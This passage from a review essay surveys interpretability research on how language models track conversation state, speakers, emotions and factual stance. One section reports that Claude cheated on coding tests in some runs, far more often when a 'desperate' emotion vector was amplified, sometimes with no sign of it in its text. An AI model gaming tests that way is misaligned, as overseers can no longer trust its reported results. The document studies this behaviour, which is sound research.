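The researchers also blocked attention to trace how the model retrieves the answer. In the same Gemma model, accuracy fell from 98% to 37% when the reply position could not attend to the queried word in the question, and to 8% when they also blocked attention to the token after it. In a lexical case, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the queried word could not attend to any of the list items. In a reflexive case, blocking its attention to the earlier copy of the same word and the token after that copy cut accuracy to 6%. So reflexive retrieval needs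 two look-ups, one for the pointer and one for the answer.

Swapping the signals at the words in the list worked almost as well as swapping them at the reply position. The activations at "north" therefore seem to carry information beyond the word itself, such as its place in the list and the person it goes with. This is direct evidence that the model stores a record and uses it, and the result can be explained without a running summary.

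These lists are simpler than a conversation, though. Every item is different and no item is later revised, so the experiments don't show what happens when a new value conflicts with an old one. They also didn't ask directly about order, with questions like "Which area came first?" With only two areas, the model should easily tell their positions apart, but that is an extrapolation.

When the researchers put 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical signal weakened, and positional information nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could be why models often miss things in the middle of a long context.

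### When activations look like a map

Some researchers have argued that models do more than look up links, and also build a model of whatever the context describes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk, always moving to a neighbouring word, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the list of words visited, not the grid itself.

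After enough words, the model mostly predicted valid neighbours. The researchers also averaged its activations for each word and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most, a method called principal component analysis. The plot looked like the grid. To measure the match, they used the Dirichlet energy

E = Σ_{i,j} A_{ij} ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_{ij} is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb, and Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its activations to match the grid and that this allows it to do the task.

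They considered the possibility that the model simply copies what came after a word before. If the walk is l words long and the grid has n words, they put the chance that a given word has already come up at

p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

For 16 words, p is above 99% after 100 steps, but Llama needs about a thousand steps to reach 90% accuracy. This gap rules out perfect copying, but not a copying circuit that gets stronger with more examples.

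Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues for the copying explanation. Every word in a random walk is a neighbour of the word before it, so an induction circuit that repeats an earlier pair always makes a valid move. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 30%. Switching off 32 random heads only cut it to about 85%.

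Previous-token heads could also explain the plot. They add information about the preceding word to each word's activations, and in a random walk that word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, the activation for "apple" therefore contains a little of each of its neighbours. Arditi imitated this by giving each word a random vector e_i and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors:

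ẽ_i = e_i + (1/|N(i)|) Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} e_j

where N(i) is the set of neighbours of word i. The random vectors had formed a shapeless cloud, but after this one step the plot showed the grid. In Llama itself, the grid survived without the induction heads but broke up without the previous-token heads. This account has a gap that Arditi acknowledges: previous-token heads work from the start, yet the grid becomes clear only late in the walk.

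The model probably uses the grid to make its predictions. When Park and colleagues moved a word's activation to another word's place in the plot, the model's top prediction on the grid was a neighbour of the new place in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Ransome replicated the work in a personal blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, and erased the three directions that carried most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while erasing three random directions had no effect.

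So the model uses information in those directions, but it may not be using them as a map. An induction circuit relies on information about which word came before which, and neighbour mixing leaves behind the same information, so erasing the grid may simply damage the circuit.

A better test is a task that copying cannot solve. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) showed models a random walk through words arranged in a line or grid, then several pairs of words two steps apart in a fixed direction, and asked for the partner of a new word. The four open models they tested got at most about 40% right on the four-by-four grid, even though their activations reflected the grid's layout. Some models got more than 75% right when given each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5,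 which reason in text before answering, did better when the words formed a line but failed on grids.

The open models continued a walk on the grid well when it was prefilled at the start of their reply. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, even though this added only a small delay. The grid was equally clear in their activations in both cases. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert".

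Models do sometimes use these representations. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put worked examples from other grids before the question, with the words arranged differently each time. Performance improved in all nine models they tested. The examples didn't make the grid easier to read from the activations, but erasing it now did more damage relative to erasing random directions. The examples seem to have made the models use information they already had, although only in part. The researchers warn that shortcuts such as eliminating wrong answers also contributed to the improvement.

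So a map-like pattern in the activations is about as informative as a successful probe. If a plot from the restaurant search showed "centre" next to "Casa Bruno", the model might have recorded where the restaurant is, or the two might only have appeared next to each other in the text. To find out, a researcher could erase the pattern and ask a question the model can't answer by copying, such as whether the two recommended restaurants are in the same part of town.

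## Whether models keep a current summary of the conversation

In the list experiments, every fact stays true, but a running summary matters most when facts change. For example, when the user in the restaurant search switches from the north to the centre, the context contains both words. The model could update a stored state for the current area, or work out the area from the two words only when needed.

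Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, looked for such a state in eight open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used dialogues from MultiWOZ, which covers tasks such as booking restaurants and hotels, and Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), which covers 45 services. Both datasets include labels for what the user wants at each turn, in much the same form as the tables in older booking systems. The labels give a domain (restaurant), the slots the user has specified (area, price), their values (centre, cheap) and anything the user has asked for, such as a phone number.

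The input to each model contains the dialogue and an instruction to write a database query, such as "domain: restaurant; area: centre", but not these labels. For each model, Dokme and Heck chose one layer in advance, about 70% of the way through the network. They trained linear probes at that layer on one set of dialogues and tested them on another.

### Slots without values

The probes could read some parts of the label table at the reply position much better than others. The table below gives F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the eight models.

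| What the probe reads | Where it reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Which domain is active | Reply position | F1 of 0.926–0.976 |
| Which slots the user has specified | Reply position | F1 of 0.752–0.808 |
| What the user has asked for | Reply position | F1 of 0.662–0.802 |
| The exact value of a slot | Where the user stated it | 96.1–99.3% correct |
| The exact value of a slot | Reply position | 18.2–31.3% correct |
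| The exact value of a slot | Just after the slot's name | 61.8–94.2% correct |

The last three rows use the same 3,255 cases, in which the user had stated the value exactly three turns earlier. In the restaurant search, a probe at the reply position could usually detect that the user had specified an area, but could rarely identify which one.

The high scores at the original mention are partly trivial, because the word itself appears there. The low scores at the reply position are more informative, because the architecture allows a model to gather all the current values there.

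For the last row, the researchers added "domain: restaurant; area:" after the reply position and probed at the final colon. This made the value much easier to read, so the models seem to retrieve it once they know which slot to fill. In the smallest Qwen model, this worked for slots with a short list of possible values (82–98%) but not for names, times and numbers of guests or nights (3–36%).

The task format may contribute to this result. A query has to start with the domain, so at the reply position the model doesn't yet need the area to predict the next token. In an ordinary chat, the reply might begin "In the centre, I'd suggest", so the area could be readable earlier.

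### After the user changes the area

A later change of mind can't alter the activations at "north", so the old value survives there. In 304 updates from SGD, a probe that chose between the old and the new value was right 87–90% of the time at the old mention and 89–94% at the new one. For the model to keep a running summary, the reply position would have to mark one of the two as current.

The probes showed almost no sign of this. On the same updates, they picked the current value only 48–58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Dokme and Heck also wrote pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue that determined which value was correct. The earlier value was correct in half of these dialogues, so a probe could not succeed by always picking the latest. The probes' accuracy on these dialogues was 51–59%. Small neural networks did no better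 than linear probes on the four models where the researchers tried them.

The larger models did better than the probes. A model passed a pair only if it chose correctly in both dialogues, so one that always picked the same value would fail. Qwen-7B passed 2.7% of pairs, Qwen-72B 59.8% and Llama-70B 72.1%. On the dialogues that the probe got wrong, the two largest models and Mistral-24B still chose correctly 76–82% of the time, about as often as they did overall. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the probe's mistakes about what these models can work out.

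### What happens when researchers change the old words

To find out whether the models use the original mentions, Dokme and Heck intervened on them in three ways.

They first stopped every later position from attending to a value the user had stated at least three turns earlier. The share of correct values fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking other text of the same length changed it by less than one percentage point. The slot probes gave the same answer as before the block about 98% of the time. With "centre" blocked in the restaurant search, for example, the activations would still indicate that the user had specified an area, but the model would often get the area wrong. This doesn't rule out a summary, because the block would also stop later tokens from using the word "centre" to build one.

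The second intervention replaced the activations at the value with those from a dialogue where the user had said something else, such as "south" instead of "centre". The models then named the substituted value in 58–67% of cases, up from 9–12%. Inserting random vectors, or the right activations in the wrong place, did not reverse the models' preference for the original value.

The third intervention compares the same word when it is current and when it is out of date. Adapted to the restaurant search, the user asks for the north and later says to make it the centre instead. In one version the user then confirms the change, and in the other the user cancels it and goes back to the first area. The word "north" is in the same place in both versions. The researchers measured the model's preference for it as

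z = log P(north) − log P(centre)

and recorded how far z fell when they masked the word "north". Averaged over the eight models, it fell by 14.66 when the north was still the user's choice and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. A fall of 6.31 divides the odds of "north" against "centre" by about 550, so the outdated word still had a considerable effect on the probabilities.

That doesn't mean it had much effect on the answer. Masking the only mention of the north will make "north" less likely whatever its status. If the model already strongly favours the centre, its choice stays the same. The difference between the two versions is better evidence, and it shows that the models take the user's final instruction into account.

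Dokme and Heck had two of the smaller models handle thousands of simulated bookings and examined the cases in which the user had changed a value. Qwen-7B used the old value in 29 of 753 cases, and Llama-8B in 121 of 884. Masking the mention of the old value corrected 17 of Qwen's errors and 47 of Llama's, while masking unrelated or random text corrected at most 11%. When the models had used the current value, masking the old mention almost never made the query wrong (0.3% and 1.3%), but masking the current one usually did (90% and 84%). An outdated mention therefore seldom affects these models' queries, but when they do use an outdated value, that mention is often the cause.

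Right after an update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. The models may still have been using the new value, because someone may have repeated it by then and the researchers masked only the original mentions.

### Append, select, deploy

Dokme and Heck describe the whole pattern as append, select, deploy. The model adds new information to the old without overwriting it. It then has to select what currently applies and use it in the output. In the restaurant search, the model adds "centre" to "north", selects "centre" when it needs an area, and puts it in the query.

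Each step can fail. When a query left out something the user wanted, the researchers checked whether the slot probe detected the missing slot at the reply position. They also supplied the slot's name and checked whether the model gave the current value a higher probability than any competing value. They then tested the model by adding only the missing slot's name to its own query and letting it continue. The table gives the results for Qwen-7B.

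| Kind of failure | What it looks like in the restaurant search | Omissions | Fixed by adding the slot's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The probe finds no sign that the user specified an area | 230 | 48% |
| Binding | The probe registers an area, but the model prefers the north | 38 | 13% |
| Deployment | The probe registers an area and the model doesn't prefer a wrong one, but the query has no area | 197 | 93% |
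| Unclear | The measurements don't settle it | 222 | 55% |

Llama-8B's rates were lower but in the same order, from 49% for deployment failures to 4% for binding failures. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the second measurement and the fix both supply the slot's name. The mix of failures also varied between models, with deployment failures making up 55% of omissions in OLMo-7B and 11% in Mistral-7B.

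The deployment failures suggest that activations can contain information about the user's wishes that is missing from the reply. Dokme and Heck used this information in a small program that corrects the model's queries. It adds slots that the probe marks as active, removes those it marks as inactive, and takes the values from the user's messages. Across five models, the share of exactly correct queries rose from 32% to 62%, and the share of completed tasks from 27% to 37%. Deleting impossible values from the queries would have raised the share of correct queries to only 45%. In a separate test on two models, the program did much worse with probe readings from other conversations, so it was relying on information specific to the conversation it was correcting.

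### The same pattern with boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in a simpler task. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, they gave models a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects. The models then had to complete a phrase like "Box 1 contains the".

If a model keeps a running summary, the location of every object should be available at the last token of the final phrase, whichever box the text asks about. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the whole arrangement placed fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects correctly (chance is about 12%). Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time (chance is 50%). The researchers also tried the other tokens in the final phrase and the full stop after the last instruction, but the last token worked best.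 They conclude that the model collects the relevant information in parallel once the text specifies the box, without working through the changes in order.

The shortcut can cause mistakes. When an instruction removes an object from a box, the model attaches a tag that suppresses the object's name in general, rather than recording that the object has left that particular box. Tang and colleagues predicted new kinds of mistakes from this mechanism and then observed them.

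Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, studied how four Gemma and Llama models handle swaps. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, the text says to swap them, and the question is what Box R contains now. They copied activations between texts and found that information about the sock came straight from its first mention, while information about the boxes passed through positions after the swap instruction. The models seemed to keep the original pairs and look up what had been in Box S when asked about Box R, rather than rewrite the whole arrangement after the swap.

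Both studies support the append and select steps, in different models from most of those that Dokme and Heck used. They also share a weakness with Dokme and Heck's study, because the final query specifies exactly which item to look up.

### Getting lost over several turns

If models have to work out what currently applies each time they reply, long exchanges should give them more chances to go wrong. Performance does fall when a task unfolds over several turns. The best-known evidence is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which split 600 tasks, such as coding and maths problems, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole task at once. Putting the same pieces into a single message preserved 95% of the original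 performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

The researchers ran each task ten times and separated two components:

- aptitude, A = the 90th percentile of the scores, or how well the model does when things go well;
- unreliability, U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between good and bad runs.

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied far more from one run to the next. Laban and colleagues suggest this happens because models answer too early and fill in missing details with assumptions, rely too much on their own earlier answers, neglect the middle turns, and write long replies that introduce more assumptions. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what users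 mean and how models interpret them, not to a lack of ability.

When the last message repeated everything the user had said, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when given the full instruction at the start. The repeated facts were already in the context, so the improvement is hard to attribute to restoring lost information. The remaining gap may be due to the model's earlier attempts, which were still in the context.

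Newer models have improved, though unevenly. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on later models, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10–20%.

The original test only adds information, so it includes no change like the one from north to centre. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests conversations in which users also revise details and switch to related tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 solved. Each kind of change happened twice per conversation.

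| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals details gradually | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revises details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switches task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Differences of a few points may be noise, since each column has only 50 to 200 tasks. Still, GPT-5.5's scores fell only slightly when the user revised a detail, and the change from north to centre is this kind of revision. In maths and database queries, switching tasks lowered its scores more than revising did. When Tack and colleagues asked the older GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches.

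They also gave GPT-5.5 a correct summary of the user's current request at every turn. When the user switched tasks, this raised its score on database queries from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached when it got everything at once. Some errors persist even with an accurate summary in the context, which resembles the deployment failures in the booking dialogues.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, found an even sharper contrast between keeping track of facts and acting on them. Nine recent models passed 87–96% of tests that required them to follow explicit changes amid distractions, but only about 25% of tests that required them to notice that a project had outgrown the user's means or that a plan no longer made sense. In one example, a beginner's stock-keeping spreadsheet grows over several turns into a company-wide system, and the user asks for a schedule to build it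 in a couple of months. A model remarks on the complexity but still provides the schedule. Many failures disappeared when the models got the same facts in a single message. Visible summaries of the conversation so far improved one model's results by 7.3% but made almost no difference overall.

None of these scores can show whether a model keeps a summary, because a model with an unreliable summary could make the same mistakes as a model with none.

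### Could there still be a summary?

A reasonable reading of the booking dialogues is that, for exact values, these eight models have no running summary, only a record that they search. This reading could be wrong in several ways.

The probes examined one layer at one position, so they could have missed a state spread across several layers, like the one Shai and colleagues found in their small transformer. The larger models' correct choices show that they work out the current value at some point, perhaps in later layers or only after writing the slot's name. If they do so only after writing the name, they don't need a summary at the reply position. They could have a summary there if they work out the value earlier, in a form the probes can't read.

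Balcells and colleagues showed with sequences of letters that language models can also form and use an up-to-date state. No letter in those sequences gives the current state, but the user's messages contain the word "centre", which a model can simply look up.

The successful probes show that information about domains and slots is present at the reply position, but not that the model uses it. The models therefore have something like a partial summary, without most of the slots' values. Dokme and Heck never altered this information inside the model to see whether the query would change, and their correction program works on the finished query. The deployment failures suggest that the models sometimes don't use the information. The probes also don't show whether a model carries it forward from turn to turn or rebuilds it before each reply, and only carrying it forward would match the claim "I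 keep a running summary and update it".

The results may also not extend to other models and tasks. The largest of the eight models has 72 billion parameters, all eight are open models well behind the best systems of 2026, and the ability to pick the current value improved greatly with size. The dialogues are about bookings with a fixed set of slots, and the output is a query. A conversation about a legal dispute or a friend's illness has no fixed slots, and it may be harder to look up a single word that gives the current state. A summary might be more useful to a model in such conversations, but it would also be much harder to specify what a probe should look for.

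## Whether models represent the speakers, the mood and the standpoint of a conversation

The booking experiments looked for facts that users state, such as an area or a price. A conversation also has properties that nobody states. Suppose the user in the restaurant search changes the area by writing, "No, the centre, as I told you before." The request is the same as in the original example, but the user is now annoyed, and wrong about what they said earlier. A good reply depends on who said what, the user's mood, and the standpoint the model takes, meaning whether it goes along with the false claim and apologises for a mistake it never made.

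### Who is speaking

The chat template labels every turn, so a model could identify the speaker from the markers alone, but models don't necessarily learn to do this. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained small open models from the Llama and Gemma families to tell the system message from the user's message. In about 2,300 examples, the system message set a task and the user's message was ambiguous. For instance, the task was to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user wrote, "What if humans could live forever?" The model had to classify the question instead of answering it.

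Training made the models better at following the system message, but they did this by learning which kinds of task usually appear there and treating those as instructions wherever they appeared. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, the output hardly changed, even though the models should now have treated the original instruction as text to process.

Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem but exposed another shortcut. The model now gave special status to the text closest to the beginning. A few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", disrupted its behaviour more when they came before the task than after it. To separate the effect of distance from that of meaning, the researchers also inserted blank tokens, or changed only the position numbers that tell the model where each token is. Either way, the further the task was from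 the beginning, the less the model treated it as an instruction.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the markers are a weak signal because models rarely see them in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text. Extra training on the markers had little effect, but leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user's message worked better. If the last token of the system message is at position k, the first token of the user's message moves from k + 1 to k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512. Models trained with this gap relied less on both shortcuts.

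The study used small models and didn't test whether they can tell the user's turns from their own. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that models also judge who is speaking partly by the style of the text. A probe that correctly identifies the speaker in ordinary conversations may therefore be detecting position, subject or style, which usually agree with the markers.

### How Anthropic looked for moods

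Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". They made a vector for each emotion in four steps:

1. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it.
2. The researchers ran the model on each story and averaged its residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
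3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions.
4. They removed the main directions in which activations also varied in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

Before the last step, the vector for emotion e is

v_e = h̄_e − (1/171) Σ_{e′} h̄_{e′}

where h̄_e is the average activation for stories about e. Researchers can then measure how far the residual stream at any token points along v_e. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

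The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active at the reply position when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

These representations also affect what the model does. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities, it was more likely to choose an activity if they added the "blissful" vector to its description, and less likely if they added "hostile". In another experiment, the model had to write programs but could not pass the tests without cheating. It cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate", and in about 70% when they strongly amplified it. In one example with "desperate" amplified, the model cheated without any sign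 of desperation in what it wrote, so the tone of a reply does not always reveal the state behind it.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B before any chat training and found an arrangement of vectors similar to Claude's. In both models, the main direction of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and correlated with human ratings (0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma). Much of this arrangement was already present in the vectors Gemma assigns to words before its first layer, so part of it probably reflects how people use emotional words. Hollowell didn't test whether Gemma uses the vectors or how they behave in a chat.

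### A mood for the next few words

Sofroniew and colleagues found that, at a given token, these vectors mark the emotion relevant to the current text and to what is likely to come next. They don't show how someone feels over a whole conversation.

The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differed from those expected in the reply. In one, the user says AI systems make them nervous. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to their activity at the reply position (a correlation of 0.11), where "loving" rose in all eight cases. Activity at the reply position also predicted the emotional tone of the reply's first 20 tokens better than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.87 against 0.59). So for the annoyed user in the restaurant search, the state at the reply position may be closer to calm or apologetic than to annoyed.

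Some of the earlier mood does carry forward. In another test, a user says their marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then describes an anniversary party in the same words either way. In the later layers, "happy" stayed slightly more active throughout the description when the marriage was going well, and the difference became large at the reply position.

The model can also recover a particular person's emotion. The researchers wrote texts in which one person felt one emotion and a second person felt another. When the text later mentioned each person again, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This resembles the lists of friends and areas, where a later mention of Dan lets the model retrieve "centre".

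Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a persistent state that would represent a speaker's emotion at every token, even where the emotion was not relevant. They trained a probe to recognise 15 emotions in dialogues that began with a description of a character's feelings. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
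| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

Despite these results, the probe failed a broader test. On ordinary documents its readings were very weak, and the passages with the strongest readings had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They don't rule out a persistent state, but think any such state is either in a form that linear probes can't read or implicit in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it.

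*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) offers some evidence from two much smaller models, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B. It tested whether a probe could identify the user's original emotion from activations up to 400 tokens into the model's reply. The probe's accuracy declined as the reply went on, more slowly for anger and fear than for joy and surprise. This partial persistence is hard to interpret, because an angry user may get an apologetic reply, and the probe could be detecting the apology.

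### The present speaker and the other speaker

To see how Claude keeps two speakers' moods apart, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each speaker's emotion at random. They then computed separate vectors for the human's and the assistant's emotions on each speaker's turns.

| Whose emotion | On the human's turn | On the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
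| The human's | Present-speaker vector | Other-speaker vector |
| The assistant's | Other-speaker vector | Present-speaker vector |

For a given emotion, the two present-speaker vectors were nearly the same, as were the two other-speaker vectors, but the present-speaker vectors were almost at right angles to the other-speaker vectors. The model therefore represents the annoyance of whoever is speaking differently from the annoyance of the person they are speaking to. The other-speaker vectors also seemed to partly represent how the present speaker might react.

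Replacing the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar vectors. The researchers found no vectors reserved for the assistant. They compare the model to an author keeping track of several characters, including the assistant.

This limits what we can conclude from an active emotion vector. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that believing a friend is upset is different from being upset, and that an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain. The same vectors are used for the assistant, the user and fictional characters, so their activity doesn't show that the model has a special way of registering a state as its own. It does show that the model can tell two parties in a conversation apart, if only by whose turn it is.

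### Does a mood count if the model has to rebuild it?

Suppose the annoyed user then asks three polite questions about parking, and the model sounds apologetic every time. A waiter who behaved like this would probably still feel bad about the complaint. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that in the model, similar emotion representations instead become active again at each step, perhaps because attention retrieves them from earlier in the conversation. Because a transformer can look up the past, it doesn't need ongoing activity to maintain a state, as a brain does. The researchers leave open whether this difference matters.

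Under Harding's criteria, a model represents the user's annoyance at the moment it replies if its state at the reply position carries information about that annoyance, shapes the reply and could be mistaken. This holds even if the model has to rebuild the state at that point. People also reconstruct things they know, such as their mother's birthday, and can have a representation of them without keeping them constantly in mind.

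We usually think of a mood as something happening, unlike a birth date stored in memory. Williams applies this distinction to pleasant and unpleasant states. The pain of a stubbed toe lasts for a while, whereas the belief that stubbing a toe hurts can stay in memory unnoticed. The emotion vectors resemble the pain, because their activity rises and falls during the conversation. The keys and values of earlier tokens are harder to classify, because they stay in storage and affect the reply only if a later position attends to them.

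Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, argue that what attention retrieves is rich enough to provide a kind of psychological continuity. They are replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of the model's processing to the next. In their best counterexample, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, and attention carried this plan forward as Claude wrote towards the rhyme. The plan was not yet in the transcript, so a different model taking over after the first two words of the second line might have chosen another ending.

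If the same model takes over a conversation on a different server, it usually rebuilds the key-value cache from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin say this could be described either as one individual continuing after an interruption or as a new one beginning by repeating its predecessor's history. The model's next reply will be much the same whichever description is right.

Even so, a rich stored record doesn't mean that a mood stays active from one turn to the next. If the model told the user, "I've felt bad about that since you mentioned it", the claim would be true only if a state had persisted since then, and the search for such a state didn't find one. "Your earlier message is making me more apologetic" would require only that the model retrieves and uses something from that message.

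### What the model treats as true

A chat model that agrees with a user's false claim might still represent it as false. Earlier studies found directions in models' activations that separate true statements from false ones, which a researcher might use to check. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a direction keeps its meaning during a conversation, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

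They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and put both possible answers to each question in the model's turn. They recorded the activations at the answer and trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. With nothing else in the context, the probe worked well on questions it had not seen. To measure how well it separated the answers, they calculated

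margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, a_i⁺ is the factual answer to question q_i and a_i⁻ is the non-factual one. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the vacuum question, it adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores change places, it subtracts 5. A negative margin therefore means that, overall, the probe puts the answers on the wrong sides.

In the first test, the user announced a game of opposite day, and the context then showed the model answering two easy questions incorrectly. This turned the margin negative, so the probe now classified false answers as factual. A direction for ethical answers also flipped.

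One explanation is that the probe tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the factual one, rather than factuality itself. To rule this out, the researchers trained new probes on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, so a probe could succeed only by finding something that stayed the same in both.

They then used two longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as the following accuracy figures show.

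| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers counted the model's denial of conscious experience as factual, which some people would dispute. The chakra questions have clearer answers, and the reversal on those was complete.

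So the model still represented facts correctly in general. Suppose the restaurant search had turned into a long conversation in which the model praised the mystical energy of the north. A probe might then classify "Yes, the north has healing powers" as factual, while still classifying the vacuum question correctly.

### Playing a part

Lampinen and colleagues put both conversations into Gemma's context as existing scripts, which Gemma had not written. When they had Gemma hold a similar conversation about consciousness, the results were much the same.

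Science fiction had a far weaker effect. The margin barely changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the context presented as the model's response to a request for a story. It changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious, but still much less than after the conversations. The effect apparently depends on whether the context shows the model asserting something or telling a story about it.

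In another script, two copies of a language model argued over whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as they took turns. When the researchers ended the chakra conversation with the model criticising its earlier replies, the margin for the chakra questions moved partway back.

Lampinen and colleagues take this to mean that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, not that its beliefs change. Beckmann and Butlin similarly describe the factual direction as relative to a persona, the character the model has adopted. They compare it with a preference direction that another group found. The preference direction is strongly active for creative writing when the model plays its usual assistant, and for harmful tasks when the model plays an evil character.

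The argument between the two copies is the best evidence for this reading, because a change of belief would have to reverse at every turn. The replayed scripts are weaker evidence, because a replayed script might also sway a model whose beliefs change with its context.

The direction might instead track what the current speaker would assert, which on most topics is the truth. This explanation is simpler, since it doesn't require the model's view of the facts to change. Training on opposite day rules out a direction that flips whenever the answers are deliberately reversed, but not one that depends on what this speaker has been saying about this topic. If this explanation is right, the model might still represent the truth about chakras somewhere the probe didn't measure.

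The experiments can't settle this. They covered only a handful of conversations, and asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. The probe also read the activations after the answer was in the text, so the researchers couldn't test whether those activations affect the model's answer. In a separate experiment, they changed the activations just before the answer, along a direction that normally makes the model say yes. This change made the model more likely to say no after the chakra conversation, but not after the consciousness conversation.

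The flips occurred in the 27-billion-parameter model, more weakly in a 12-billion-parameter model, and hardly at all in a 4-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but its answers to the harder questions were too unreliable for the other tests. *Representations in Motion* (2026) places the result among a growing number of studies on how representations reorganise as context accumulates. Researchers therefore need to test probes at different points in a conversation.

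### When earlier behaviour carries over

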